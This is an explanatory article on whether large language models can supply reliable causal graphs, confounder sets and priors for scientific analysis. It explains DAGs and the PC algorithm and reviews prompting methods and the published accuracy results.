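# Trusting language models as sources of causal structure in scientific work

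## What is a causal graph, and why ask a language model for one?

A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what. Each variable in a study (a drug, a blood pressure reading, a person's age) appears as a point, and an arrow from A to B represents the claim that A directly causes B. Epidemiologists and other scientists use these graphs to plan how to analyse data from observation rather than experiments. Experts have traditionally drawn the graphs, but since about 2023 researchers have also been asking large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, for the arrows or for related judgements, such as which variables to hold fixed and how large an effect is likely to be. The answers matter because the analysis relies on the graph for information that the data alone cannot provide.

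### The parts of a causal graph

Researchers call a single arrow an *edge*. Rain wets the pavement, so a graph of a street would have an edge from rain to wet pavement. The edge shows only that an effect exists and which way it runs. It doesn't give the effect's sign, size or shape, as Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it sets the effect at exactly zero, while an arrow allows an effect of any size. The future does not cause the past, so most causal graphs contain no loops and are called *directed acyclic graphs*, or DAGs.

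Most analyses concern the effect of one variable, the treatment, on another, the outcome. A *confounder* is a common cause of the two. Age turns hair grey and also raises the risk of heart disease, so grey-haired people have more heart attacks even though grey hair doesn't cause them. A *mediator* lies on the route from treatment to outcome. For example, a sleeping pill makes a driver drowsy, and the drowsiness causes a crash. A *collider* is a variable with two causes. A flat battery will stop a car from starting, and so will an empty tank. The two faults are unrelated across all cars, but among cars that won't start, those with a sound battery are more likely to have an empty tank. Looking only at the cars that won't start creates this association. *Causal inference* (Pearce and Lawlor, 2017) repeats an arithmetic example from a textbook by Judea Pearl and colleagues. If two unrelated numbers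 add up to a third, knowing that the first is 3 doesn't help you work out the second unless you also know the total. If the total is 10, the second must be 7.

Adjusting for a variable means holding it fixed, either by comparing people who share the same value or by including it in a regression. The *adjustment set* is the set of variables that an analysis holds fixed to estimate a causal effect; for grey hair and heart disease it is age alone. The set should generally include confounders and exclude colliders. It should also exclude mediators if the analyst wants the whole effect of the treatment. An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone which variable is which. Pearce and Lawlor retell an example in which a drug appears to lower survival among all patients combined but raises it among men and among women separately. Sex is a confounder here, so the separate figures are the right ones.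 If the same column were instead labelled "blood pressure after treatment", which the drug can lower, the overall figures would be the right ones, and the analyst would conclude from the same numbers that the drug is harmful.

*Conditional independence* means that two variables carry no information about each other once certain others are known. If age is the only link between hair colour and heart health, then among people who are all exactly sixty, a doctor should learn nothing about the heart from hair colour. Different graphs can imply the same conditional independences, and such graphs form an *equivalence class*. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which viral exposure causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. In this graph, exposure and test result are unrelated once infection status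 is known. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if infection causes both exposure and the test result. Observed independences alone cannot distinguish these three graphs, which *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* works through with unnamed variables. People know that a positive test does not cause an infection, but they did not learn this from test results alone.

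### How the PC algorithm works

*Causal discovery* means inferring a causal graph from data with an explicit algorithm. One of the oldest such algorithms is PC, named for the first initials of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains PC with a four-variable graph that also fits the stalled car. The battery and the tank each affect whether the car starts, and a car that does not start makes its driver late.

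PC begins by joining every pair of variables with a plain line, which makes six lines here. It then deletes the line between any two variables that turn out to be independent, testing them first with no other variable held fixed, then with one held fixed, then with two, and so on. Battery and tank are independent with nothing held fixed, so PC deletes the line between them. Battery and lateness are associated, but the association vanishes among cars that all started (or all failed to), so PC deletes that line too. It deletes the line between tank and lateness for the same reason. The three remaining lines connect the car's starting to battery, tank and lateness.

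PC then works out which way the arrows point. Battery and tank both connect to starting but not to each other, and PC separated them without holding starting fixed. If starting were a link in a chain between them, or a common cause of both, they would have been associated until it was held fixed. Starting must therefore be a collider, with both arrows pointing towards it. The last arrow must run from starting to lateness. If it ran the other way, starting would also be a collider between battery and lateness, and holding it fixed could not have separated those two. PC has now recovered the whole graph.

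PC recovers less of the viral chain. It deletes the line between exposure and test, finds no collider, and leaves the other two lines without arrowheads. In general, PC outputs an equivalence class of graphs that includes the true one.

Even this much depends on assumptions:

- No unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones.
- Once the direct causes of a variable are fixed, the variable is independent of everything that it does not itself affect (the causal Markov condition).
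- The data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies (faithfulness). A drug that raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it by exactly as much through another would break this assumption, because drug and pressure would look unrelated.
- The observations are independent draws from one population, and the true graph has no loops.

If all of this holds and the independence tests give correct answers, PC converges to the true equivalence class as the sample grows without limit. Real samples are finite, and one mistaken test can harm the result. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, simulated data from a known graph of education, race, occupation and income, and ran 23 independence tests on them. One test wrongly found education and race independent with occupation held fixed, although occupation is a collider between them.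 A variant of PC that accepted all the test results could orient only part of the graph. Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *From Guess2Graph*, also start from the observation that discovery algorithms often perform poorly on limited samples.

Such conditions are common in medicine. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, found 72 medical studies that had applied discovery algorithms, nine of them using PC. Unmeasured confounding was pervasive, and more than a fifth of the studies noted small samples. Ten used FCI, an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden common causes but often can't determine whether two linked variables are connected by an arrow, a hidden common cause or both.

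### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose a clinic has measured an inflammation marker X and a fatigue score Y in a large group of patients. Both are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The relation between them is linear, both follow the Gaussian bell curve, and their correlation is 0.5. If no third variable causes both, two graphs are possible.

If inflammation causes fatigue, the data arise from Y = 0.5X + e, where e is random noise, independent of X, with a variance of 0.75. The variance of Y is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. If fatigue causes inflammation, perhaps because exhausted people move less and sleep badly, the data arise from X = 0.5Y + e′, with noise of the same variance. The two equations produce the same joint distribution of X and Y. Any dataset the clinic could collect by observation is equally probable under either graph, so observing more patients would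 not show which graph is correct.

The two graphs lead to different advice about treatment, however. Under the first graph, a drug that lowers the marker by one standard deviation and does nothing else would reduce fatigue by 0.5 standard deviations on average. Under the second, the same drug would not reduce fatigue at all, because the marker is an effect of fatigue rather than a cause. A clinic that picks the wrong graph will either withhold a useful treatment or prescribe an ineffective one.

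With only two variables, PC has nothing to hold fixed, so it returns a line without an arrowhead. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes describe methods that can sometimes orient such a line. When the relation is linear and the noise is *not* Gaussian, regressing the effect on its cause leaves a remainder that is independent of the cause, but regressing the cause on the effect leaves one that depends on the effect. Many curved relations produce a similar asymmetry. These methods require extra assumptions about the form of the relation, and the directions become harder to tell apart as the data get closer to the Gaussian case. The fatigue example has no such asymmetry, so the direction has to come from a trial of the drug, a record of which change came first, or knowledge of physiology.

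### What expert knowledge costs

Causal graphs have usually come from people who know the field. No one ever fully knows the true process behind a dataset, so Tennant and colleagues hold that researchers must postulate it from expert knowledge, theory and plausible assumptions. An expert can often rule out an arrow in seconds because it runs backwards in time or because no mechanism could produce the effect.

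Six variables allow over three million possible causal graphs. In the 144 health studies whose graphs Tennant and colleagues could examine, the median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, and for each pair somebody has to choose an arrow in one direction, an arrow in the other, or no arrow.

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe what it took to draw causal graphs properly for one project, on online consultations in English primary care. Twenty participants, including patients, doctors, researchers and health service commissioners, met three facilitators for two and a half hours. The research team also searched five academic databases and drew its own graphs from the literature. The workshop ran out of time, so the team completed the missing arrows afterwards and sent the graphs round by e-mail. The final graph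 for one outcome had 15 confounders. Both groups had named seven of these. The researchers alone had named another six, and the workshop participants alone had named the remaining two, the patient's level of English and digital literacy, so each group would have missed some confounders without the other.

Other teams report similar effort. *Central venous catheter infections* describes building a graph of bloodstream infections from catheters through interviews of about 45 minutes each with clinicians in Australia, Japan and France, followed by a workshop. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* lists a literature review, a 100-question survey and a series of group workshops.

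Many published causal graphs are built with less care, or at least reported in less detail. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 causal graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Of these, 70% came with no stated evidence for their arrows, and only 15% were reported to have involved experts. In 54%, the study adjusted for different variables from those its graph called for. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 earlier articles and found none that reported checking its graph against its own data. A language model's graph may therefore be an alternative to one that experts built carefully in a workshop, or to one that researchers guessed at without explanation.

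### Why a language model looks like a substitute

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, make the most modest case for asking a language model. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, including some causal claims. Even a model that couldn't reason its way to such a claim might repeat it, and so serve as a large database of causal links. When the two researchers gave GPT-4o an unfinished sentence about a good example of a confounder in studies of hormone replacement therapy and heart health, its first continuation was "socioeconomic status", which agrees with the research literature. If such answers generally matched expert opinion, a researcher without expertise in the field could use them to build an expert-guided graph. Their test in late 2024 of GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only mediocre agreement with experts, but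 the models have changed a great deal since.

Li and Russo point out that discovery algorithms don't use the names and descriptions of variables. PC, for example, would treat "smoking" and "lung cancer" the same as two columns headed V1 and V2. A language model works from this unused information. It can also answer questions about all 66 pairs quickly, without the need to convene a meeting.

Zheng, Verma and colleagues, including Spirtes, object to asking a language model for a causal graph at all in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026). A model trained to predict text may produce an arrow because the evidence supports it, because many people believe it, because of how the question was worded, or because it has made up a mechanism, and once the arrow is in the graph nobody can tell which. The objection is stronger in cases like the fatigue example, where the data fit both graphs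 equally well. Scientists most need outside help in these cases, but the data cannot reveal whether the model's answer is wrong. The same objection applies to human experts, though one can at least ask them where a belief came from and check.

### What scientists ask a model for

Some researchers ask a language model for a causal graph, either all at once or one arrow at a time. They can use the graph directly to work out an adjustment set, or give it to a discovery algorithm to settle arrow directions that the independence tests leave open. With an algorithm, they can enter the model's claims as *hard constraints*, which the algorithm cannot overrule, or as *soft priors*, which are probabilities that relevant data can outweigh.

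To score a proposed graph, researchers compare it with a *reference graph*, usually one that experts drew and published. *Precision* is the share of proposed edges that are right, and *recall* is the share of true edges that the model found. If the reference graph has seven variables and eight edges, and a model proposes ten edges of which six are right, precision is 6/10 = 0.60 and recall is 6/8 = 0.75. *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it falls towards zero if either of them does. Plain accuracy can make a bad model look good. In this example, the seven variables allow 42 possible arrows, so a model that proposed none would be right about 34 of them, or 81%.

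Kumar and colleagues measured precision, recall and F1 for five open-weight models of 31 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. On a reference graph of this size, the models averaged a precision of 0.61, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.68, though the graph may have been in some models' training data. On a graph with 186 variables, they still found nearly half of the true edges, but fewer than two in every hundred proposed edges were right (a precision of 0.018).

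Others skip the graph and ask for a list of confounders. They use the list as the adjustment set in a regression, so a missing confounder or a wrongly included collider biases the estimate. *SurroPilot* (2026), which presents a platform for evaluating trial endpoints, reports that GPT-5.4 recovered 88% of the covariates that experts had selected in one HIV dataset. That figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many unneeded variables the model also listed.

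The remaining request is for a *prior*, a probability distribution over the likely size of an effect, set before anyone looks at the new data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data. If the prior for a slope is centred on 0.3, the estimate from the data alone is 0.5, and both are Gaussian and equally uncertain, the combined estimate is 0.4. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, note that compiling a prior from the literature takes a lot of work and is hard to do objectively, so many analysts settle for a very wide one, which discards existing knowledge. They described a heart disease model to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and asked for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, with reasons. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a similar use, in which a language model acts as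 the domain expert for prediction tasks with few labelled examples, such as detecting urinary tract infections.

A prior of this kind assumes a direction for the arrow. A well-chosen distribution for the slope of fatigue on inflammation describes the drug's effect only if inflammation causes fatigue.

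## How is a causal graph drawn out of a language model?

A researcher can ask a language model about two variables at a time, about three, about everything that one variable causes, or about the whole graph at once. The choice determines how many questions are needed and which mistakes the finished graph is likely to contain. The table shows the number of questions needed for 11 variables, the size of an Alzheimer's disease graph that several teams have used as a test, and for 186, the size of the largest graph that Kumar and colleagues tried.

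| What one question covers | Questions for n variables | n = 11 | n = 186 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pair, with three possible answers | n(n − 1)/2 | 55 | 17,205 | Too many arrows, and loops |
| A pair in one direction, yes or no | n(n − 1) | 110 | 34,410 | The same, and "yes" to both directions |
| Everything that one variable causes | n + 1 | 12 | 187 | Early mistakes that later answers can't correct |
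| Three variables | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 165 | 1,055,240 | Cost, and loops after merging |
| The whole graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | Missing arrows |

### Asking about every pair

*Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual wording of a pairwise question. The question describes two variables and offers three answers: "Changing A causes a change in B", "Changing B causes a change in A", or no causal relationship. A program repeats the question for every pair and joins the arrows into a graph. Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately. They asked about 2.5 million questions to cover six graphs with 12 models and five styles of prompt.

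The model answers each question without regard to the rest of the graph, so its arrows can form a loop. For example, it might reasonably agree that poor sleep causes low mood, that low mood causes inactivity and that inactivity causes poor sleep. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about pairs of variables in Child, a 20-variable graph of heart disease in newborn babies. The answers contained more than 10,000 loops, since a few wrong arrows can create many loops. Turning the answers into the reference graph, which has only 25 arrows, would have meant adding, deleting or reversing 148 arrows.

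Asking the model for its reasoning and showing it a few worked examples help. On a 22-variable graph of nerve pain, this cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's loops from over 5,000 to 5 and the corrections from 212 to 64. The examples need care, though, because one that the team presented as correct had "family disease" causing "gene", which looks backwards. The model can also be used to fix loops. *CauTion* (2026) includes a prompt that lists the doubtful arrows in a loop and tells the model to flip or remove them.

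### Working outwards from the root causes

To handle larger graphs, Jiralerspong and colleagues used breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network layer by layer. One of their test graphs, Asia, links eight variables related to lung disease. The program first lists all eight and asks the model for those "unaffected by any other variables". The model should name smoking and a recent visit to Asia. In the next prompt, the program repeats the arrows found so far and asks which variables smoking causes. It adds the answers, such as lung cancer and bronchitis, to a queue and asks the same question about each variable in the queue. It leaves out any arrow that would close a loop.

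With GPT-4 in early 2024, breadth-first search scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, compared with 0.50 for pairwise questions. On Child, it scored 0.46, compared with 0.23. It reached 0.35 on a nerve pain graph of 221 variables, where the pairwise method would have needed 24,310 questions. These were the best scores from four settings of the model's randomness, so a typical run would probably do worse. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) ran both methods five times with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Breadth-first search had a higher mean F1 on the Alzheimer's graph (0.65 against 0.59) but a lower one on Child (0.13 against 0.22).

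The method can't revise an earlier answer. If two arrows would close a loop, the program keeps whichever came first, even if it's wrong. A bad first answer can ruin the whole graph. In one of Nagesh and colleagues' runs, the model labeled every variable a root cause, and the resulting graph was empty.

### Asking for the whole graph

The simplest prompt lists the variables and asks for all the arrows between them. Nagesh and colleagues ask the model to "Propose a directed causal graph over ALL of these variables", then tell it to include only direct causes, avoid loops, leave out any arrow without a clear mechanism, and use the exact variable names. *CauScientist* (2026) tells the model to work out the direct causes of each variable before proposing a graph. Li and Russo ask instead for a list of required directions and a list of forbidden ones. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and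 Constantinou, 2026) asks for the probability that each arrow exists and for a confidence in its direction. It tells the model to omit any arrow with a probability of 50% or less, which keeps the replies short.

A single reply of this kind from GPT-4o-mini averaged an F1 of 0.65 on the Alzheimer's graph and 0.22 on Child, about the same as the better of the two older methods on each. Nagesh and colleagues therefore drew three graphs from the model, then had it merge the best two and then edit the result. This raised the scores to 0.69 and 0.30, and it takes three requests regardless of the number of variables.

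Pairwise questions produce too many arrows, but whole-graph prompts tend to leave some out. In one comparison on Child, the pairwise graph had 134 arrows and the merged whole-graph one had 20. A single missing arrow can change the conclusion of an analysis. In the Alzheimer's reference graph, sex affects brain volume, which affects the score on a cognitive test. None of the five merged graphs had the arrow from sex to brain volume, so an analyst using any of them would have found no effect of sex on the score. The model had proposed this arrow in only one of its fifteen first attempts, and then deleted it when told to remove weakly justified arrows. The editing step still improved the average F1, because F1 also counts the reference graph's 18 other arrows.

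### Asking for order instead of arrows

Vashishtha and colleagues think that researchers have been wrong to ask language models for the arrows between pairs of variables. Whether an arrow is correct depends on the other variables in the graph, which a question about one pair may not mention. Suppose that smoking damages the lungs and that lung damage causes respiratory disease. Any doctor would say that smoking causes respiratory disease, but an arrow straight from smoking to respiratory disease is an error if lung damage is one of the variables in the graph. If lung damage is not in the graph, the same arrow is correct, a point that Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) also make in *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models*.

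The errors accumulate even if the expert knows everything. If 11 variables form a single chain, each causing the next, an expert who is asked whether one variable in each pair causes the other will correctly answer yes for all 55 pairs, although the chain has only 10 arrows. The resulting graph has a precision of 10/55, or 0.18. In any graph, each variable adds one surplus arrow for every variable it affects only indirectly.

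Yet the same 55 answers give exactly the right *causal order*, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Indirect causes also come before their effects, so a correct "yes" about one can't put anything in the wrong place. Smoking still comes before respiratory disease when lung damage is added to the list. A discovery algorithm can then use data to decide which arrows exist.

Some models seem better at telling which way a causal link points than at telling whether it is direct. Kitson and Constantinou questioned Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini about 26 published graphs and merged 18 replies for each graph. The merged graphs contained only 60% of the true links, but 96% of those pointed the right way. Among the false arrows, 7% were true arrows reversed, while 31% joined a cause to an indirect effect. The 96% may be too high, because Claude Opus 4.6 could see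 the reference graph when it wrote the variable descriptions, which may have hinted at direction. The open-weight models that Kumar and colleagues tested were poor at both tasks, accepting 40% of indirect effects and 36% of reversed arrows as direct causes.

### From an order to an adjustment set

An analyst can use a causal order to estimate the effect of a treatment by adjusting for every variable that comes before the treatment. These variables include no mediators, because effects of the treatment come later in the order, and they include every direct cause of the treatment. Any confounding between treatment and outcome must reach the treatment through one of these direct causes, so holding them fixed blocks it. The adjustment set may include a collider, but any false association the collider creates would also have to pass through a direct cause, so it is blocked too.

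This argument assumes that the order is correct and that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. Suppose income affects both vitamin use and dental visits, anxiety affects both dental visits and sleep, and nobody recorded income or anxiety. Dental visits may well come before vitamin use in the order, but adjusting for them would create a false association between vitamin use and sleep. Vashishtha and colleagues answer that many medical and social researchers already adjust for everything that precedes treatment, and they cite a guide according to which colliders like dental visits are rarer than ordinary confounders. They also concede that the adjustment set can include variables that affect only the treatment, which make the estimate less precise.

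A wrong order can cause worse errors. If it put lung damage before smoking, the analyst would adjust for lung damage, which is a mediator, and conclude that smoking has no effect on respiratory disease.

### Triplets and voting

A language model's pairwise answers often form loops, and variables in a loop have no causal order. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask about three variables at a time. In one prompt for Child, they name and describe low oxygen, grunting and a report of grunting, and ask the model to "create a directed acyclic graph" from them. With 11 variables, there are 165 sets of three. Each pair appears in nine of them, with a different third variable each time, and so gets nine votes. A vote can be for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. The majority wins, and GPT-4 settles any ties. If the merged graph still has loops, the program removes arrows on which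 the votes were divided.

Most of the reduction in error comes from voting. If each vote had a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority of nine would be wrong at most 10% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because the votes all come from one model and are affected by the same gaps in its knowledge. The third variable can also help directly when it is a mediator, because the model can then place it between the other two.

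Vashishtha and colleagues also give a proof that forbidding loops within a triplet lowers the error on each pair even without voting. However, the proof appears to count some cases once that should count two or three times. When all 25 possible three-variable graphs are counted properly, a small error rate ε rises to about 1.08ε. The ban on loops can exclude a wrong third answer when the first two are right, but it can also exclude the right one when either of the first two is wrong.

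The results are mixed. On Child, a reference graph with 20 variables and 25 arrows, merging GPT-3.5 Turbo's triplet answers produced a graph with 391 loops. After the program removed the loops, the resulting order reversed only one reference arrow, but 10 variables had no arrows left. The graph needed 28 corrections to match the reference, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 25. When the small model Phi-3 answered the questions, the final graph also had no loops, but 17 of the 25 reference arrows were reversed, more than expected from a random order of the variables.

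Human annotators also did better with triplets. On a seven-variable version of Asia, they produced an average of three loops from pairwise questions and none from triplets, although the team used the reference graph to break their ties. Asking about four variables at a time doubled the number of questions for 11 variables, to 330, without improving the order. For large graphs, the team suggests asking about each pair alongside only a fixed number of other variables.

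### Names, descriptions and retrieved papers

Any of these prompts can include more or less information about the variables. Some give only the variables' names, which is enough if a variable is called "smoking" but not if its name is a code. Every variable in Kumar and colleagues' 186-variable graph had a code-like name and a technical description, and the larger models they tested averaged an F1 of only 0.03. The names in their COVID graph were just as cryptic, but the descriptions referred to familiar ideas in public health, and the same models averaged 0.40. The COVID graph was also much smaller, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

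A prompt can also include passages from scientific papers that a search program picks out for each question, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two expert-drawn graphs about how children with cerebral palsy walk. One graph covers the energy that walking takes and has 11 variables and 30 arrows, and the other covers gait after surgery and has 8 variables and 16 arrows. The team collected more than 2,500 papers, leaving out the two that had published the reference graphs, and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, pairwise questions. They compared four retrieval programs. Naive RAG supplies plain passages, RAPTOR supplies passages and summaries at several levels of detail, and HippoRAG 2 and LightRAG first organise the papers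 into a network of linked concepts.

| What the model received | F1, energy use | F1, gait after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same, with Naive RAG | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| The same, with RAPTOR | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| The same, with HippoRAG 2 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| The same, with LightRAG | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Descriptions raised F1 on both graphs, for GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B as well, mainly by helping the models find more of the true arrows. Precision rose in only one of the six comparisons. Retrieval helped on the energy graph, where the model found 29 of the 30 arrows with RAPTOR, up from 17. It hurt on the gait graph, where the model found 13 of 16, down from 15.

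The gait scores are little help in judging whether the model can recognise a direct cause. Without retrieval, it drew an arrow between 26 of the 28 pairs of variables. Joining all 28 pairs in the correct causal order would have scored 0.73, higher than any method in the study. On the energy graph, joining every pair in the correct order would have scored 0.71, well below RAPTOR's 0.83, so the papers seem to have helped the model decide which pairs to leave unconnected in that graph.

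Batool and colleagues could not say why retrieval failed on the gait graph. They point out that papers often report associations or indirect effects, which don't justify a direct arrow, and that irrelevant passages may bury the useful ones. Naive RAG did best on the energy graph with 20 passages per question and got worse with 30.

### Data in the prompt

The prompt can also include data from the study. Jiralerspong and colleagues added the correlations between variables to their breadth-first prompts. On Child, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.57 with correlations from 1,000 simulated patients, and to 0.63 with 10,000. On Asia, its F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

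In *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, Susanti and Färber (2025) pasted 100 rows of raw data into the prompt instead. They tested the same early-2024 version of GPT-4 on Asia and two smaller graphs, Cancer and Survey (a graph of how people choose to travel), and averaged four runs. Adding the rows raised F1 on all three graphs, with both pairwise questions and breadth-first search. Pairwise F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.58 on Asia, from 0.60 to 0.66 on Cancer and from 0.45 to 0.53 on Survey, while breadth-first F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.11. Correlations computed from the data also helped on Asia and Cancer, but on Survey they cut pairwise F1 from 0.45 to 0.20.

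These graphs have between four and eight arrows, so a single arrow can change the score by about a tenth. Susanti and Färber also did not repeat the test with shuffled rows, which would look the same but contain no real associations. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether GPT-4 used the numbers or merely responded to a longer prompt. Even if GPT-4 read two columns perfectly, such as bronchitis and shortness of breath in one of the sample prompts, the data in them would not show which way the arrow points, as with inflammation and fatigue.

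## How often are the proposed causal links right, and does the model know when it is wrong?

How often the proposed links are right depends heavily on how many variables the graph has. In a 2026 test of open-weight models, most of the links they proposed for large graphs were wrong, and their stated confidence was little help in telling right links from wrong ones.

### Twelve models and 2.5 million questions

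Kumar and colleagues published this test in August 2026. They tested the five larger models, with 31 to 72 billion parameters, and seven smaller ones with 4 to 14 billion, such as Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered yes or no to each of the 41,354 possible arrows in six reference graphs, under five styles of prompt. The simplest prompt gave only the variables' names and a line of context. The others added definitions, a request for reasoning, five worked examples, or both examples and reasoning. The table shows averages for the five larger models. The last column gives the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the model's graph into the reference graph.

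| Reference graph | Variables | True arrows | Possible arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 | Corrections (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 8 | 42 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 6 |
| River Status (river ecology) | 15 | 25 | 210 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 61 |
| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20 | 26 | 380 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial failures) | 39 | 39 | 1,482 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 330 |
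| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 4,830 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 920 |
| Munin1 (nerve and muscle tests) | 186 | 273 | 34,410 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 9,300 |

A graph with no arrows would need one correction for each arrow in the reference graph. The models' graphs needed fewer corrections than that only on AsiaM, which may have been in some of the models' training data. The smaller models did worse on most graphs, with an F1 of 0.48 on AsiaM and 0.28 on COVID. Model size made no difference on Munin1.

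### Why precision collapses in large graphs

The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of variables, but the number of true arrows usually grows much more slowly. AsiaM has about four absent arrows for every true one, and Munin1 has 125. Suppose a model finds a share R of the true arrows and wrongly accepts a share F of the absent ones, and that there are k absent arrows for every true one. Then

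precision = R / (R + kF).

A model that finds half of the true arrows and wrongly accepts 5% of the absent ones would have a precision of 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.25 × 0.05) = 0.70 on AsiaM. On Munin1, the same model would find about 137 true arrows and add about 1,700 false ones, for a precision of 0.07. For half of its proposed arrows on Munin1 to be correct, it could accept no more than one absent arrow in 250.

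The models did not come close to that without also missing the true arrows. When Llama 3.3 70B saw only the names of Munin1's variables, it found one of the 273 true arrows. Given worked examples and asked to reason, it found 91% of them, but only by accepting about 70% of all possible arrows. The examples may have encouraged this, since three of the five had the answer "yes", while fewer than 1% of the possible arrows in Munin1 are real.

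### Which absent arrows the models accept

Kumar and colleagues sorted the absent arrows by how the two variables were related in the reference graph. The table pools all twelve models and all five prompts.

| What the absent arrow would join | Questions | Wrongly answered "yes" | Share of these errors with stated confidence of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect to its direct cause (a reversed arrow) | 29,559 | 36.0% | 84.6% |
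| A cause to an indirect effect | 161,520 | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Any other pair | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models were more likely to accept an arrow when the variables had some causal connection, even if it was indirect or ran the other way. They seem to detect that two variables are related more easily than how they are related. But pairs with neither kind of connection produced 89% of the false arrows, despite their lower error rate, because there were so many of them. These pooled figures mostly reflect Munin1, which supplied more than four-fifths of the questions, although the models accepted indirect effects more often than other pairs on all six graphs.

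Some of the errors on indirect effects may come from the wording of the prompts. All five use the question "does A cause B?", and most include the word "directly" only in the request for a confidence. "Yes" is a fair answer to that question when the effect is indirect, such as that of smoking on respiratory disease. A follow-up test with four of the models removed this ambiguity by defining an arrow as a direct cause and offering three answers: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no direct arrow. On Munin1, Phi-4 still drew an arrow for 13% of the pairs that had none, and Llama 3.3 70B did so for 91%. The new question raised the average F1 across four graphs for three models and lowered it for the fourth.

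### Other graphs and newer models

*CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) uses a larger set of 35 graphs, 14 from public repositories and 21 from academic papers, with a median of 16 variables. Each proposed graph is scored by the number of corrections it needs per true arrow, so lower is better and a graph with no arrows scores exactly 1. When asked for the whole graph in a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on graphs of up to ten variables. Over all 35 it scored 1.00, so its proposals were on average no closer to the reference graphs than a graph with no arrows.

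GPT-4o's errors were mostly omissions, unlike those of the models in Kumar and colleagues' test. It missed 68% of the true arrows and added one false arrow for every three true ones in the reference graph. Pairwise questions reversed this pattern. With them, on the graphs of up to ten variables, GPT-4o missed only 18% of the true arrows but added 1.49 false ones for each true one. With questions about three variables at a time, it added 2.04, though Vashishtha and colleagues designed those questions to recover a causal order rather than arrows. Babakov and colleagues suggest that a narrow question leads a model to exaggerate the importance of the few variables named in the question.

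Scores on the same graph can differ widely. On Hepar2, the larger open-weight models averaged an F1 of 0.14 with pairwise questions. Kitson and Constantinou asked Claude, Gemini and GPT models for the whole graph and merged the replies, which reached 0.42. The models, prompts and variable descriptions all differed, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them. Across 26 subjects, Kitson and Constantinou's merged graphs averaged about 0.57. Their prompt asked only for direct causes, but some arrows wrongly pointed to indirect effects, and another 30% of the false arrows joined variables with a common cause.

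All of these models are now well behind the best. The newest model from a leading laboratory with scores of this kind appears to be a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4. *MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026) tested it on three small graphs, covering cars' fuel consumption (5 variables), German weather (6) and protein signalling in cells (11). In the test, three "personas" of the model list third variables that might explain a link between A and B, then vote on whether A would still affect B directly. GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.42 on the three graphs, while GPT-4o, with different settings, averaged 0.57, 0.59 and 0.46.

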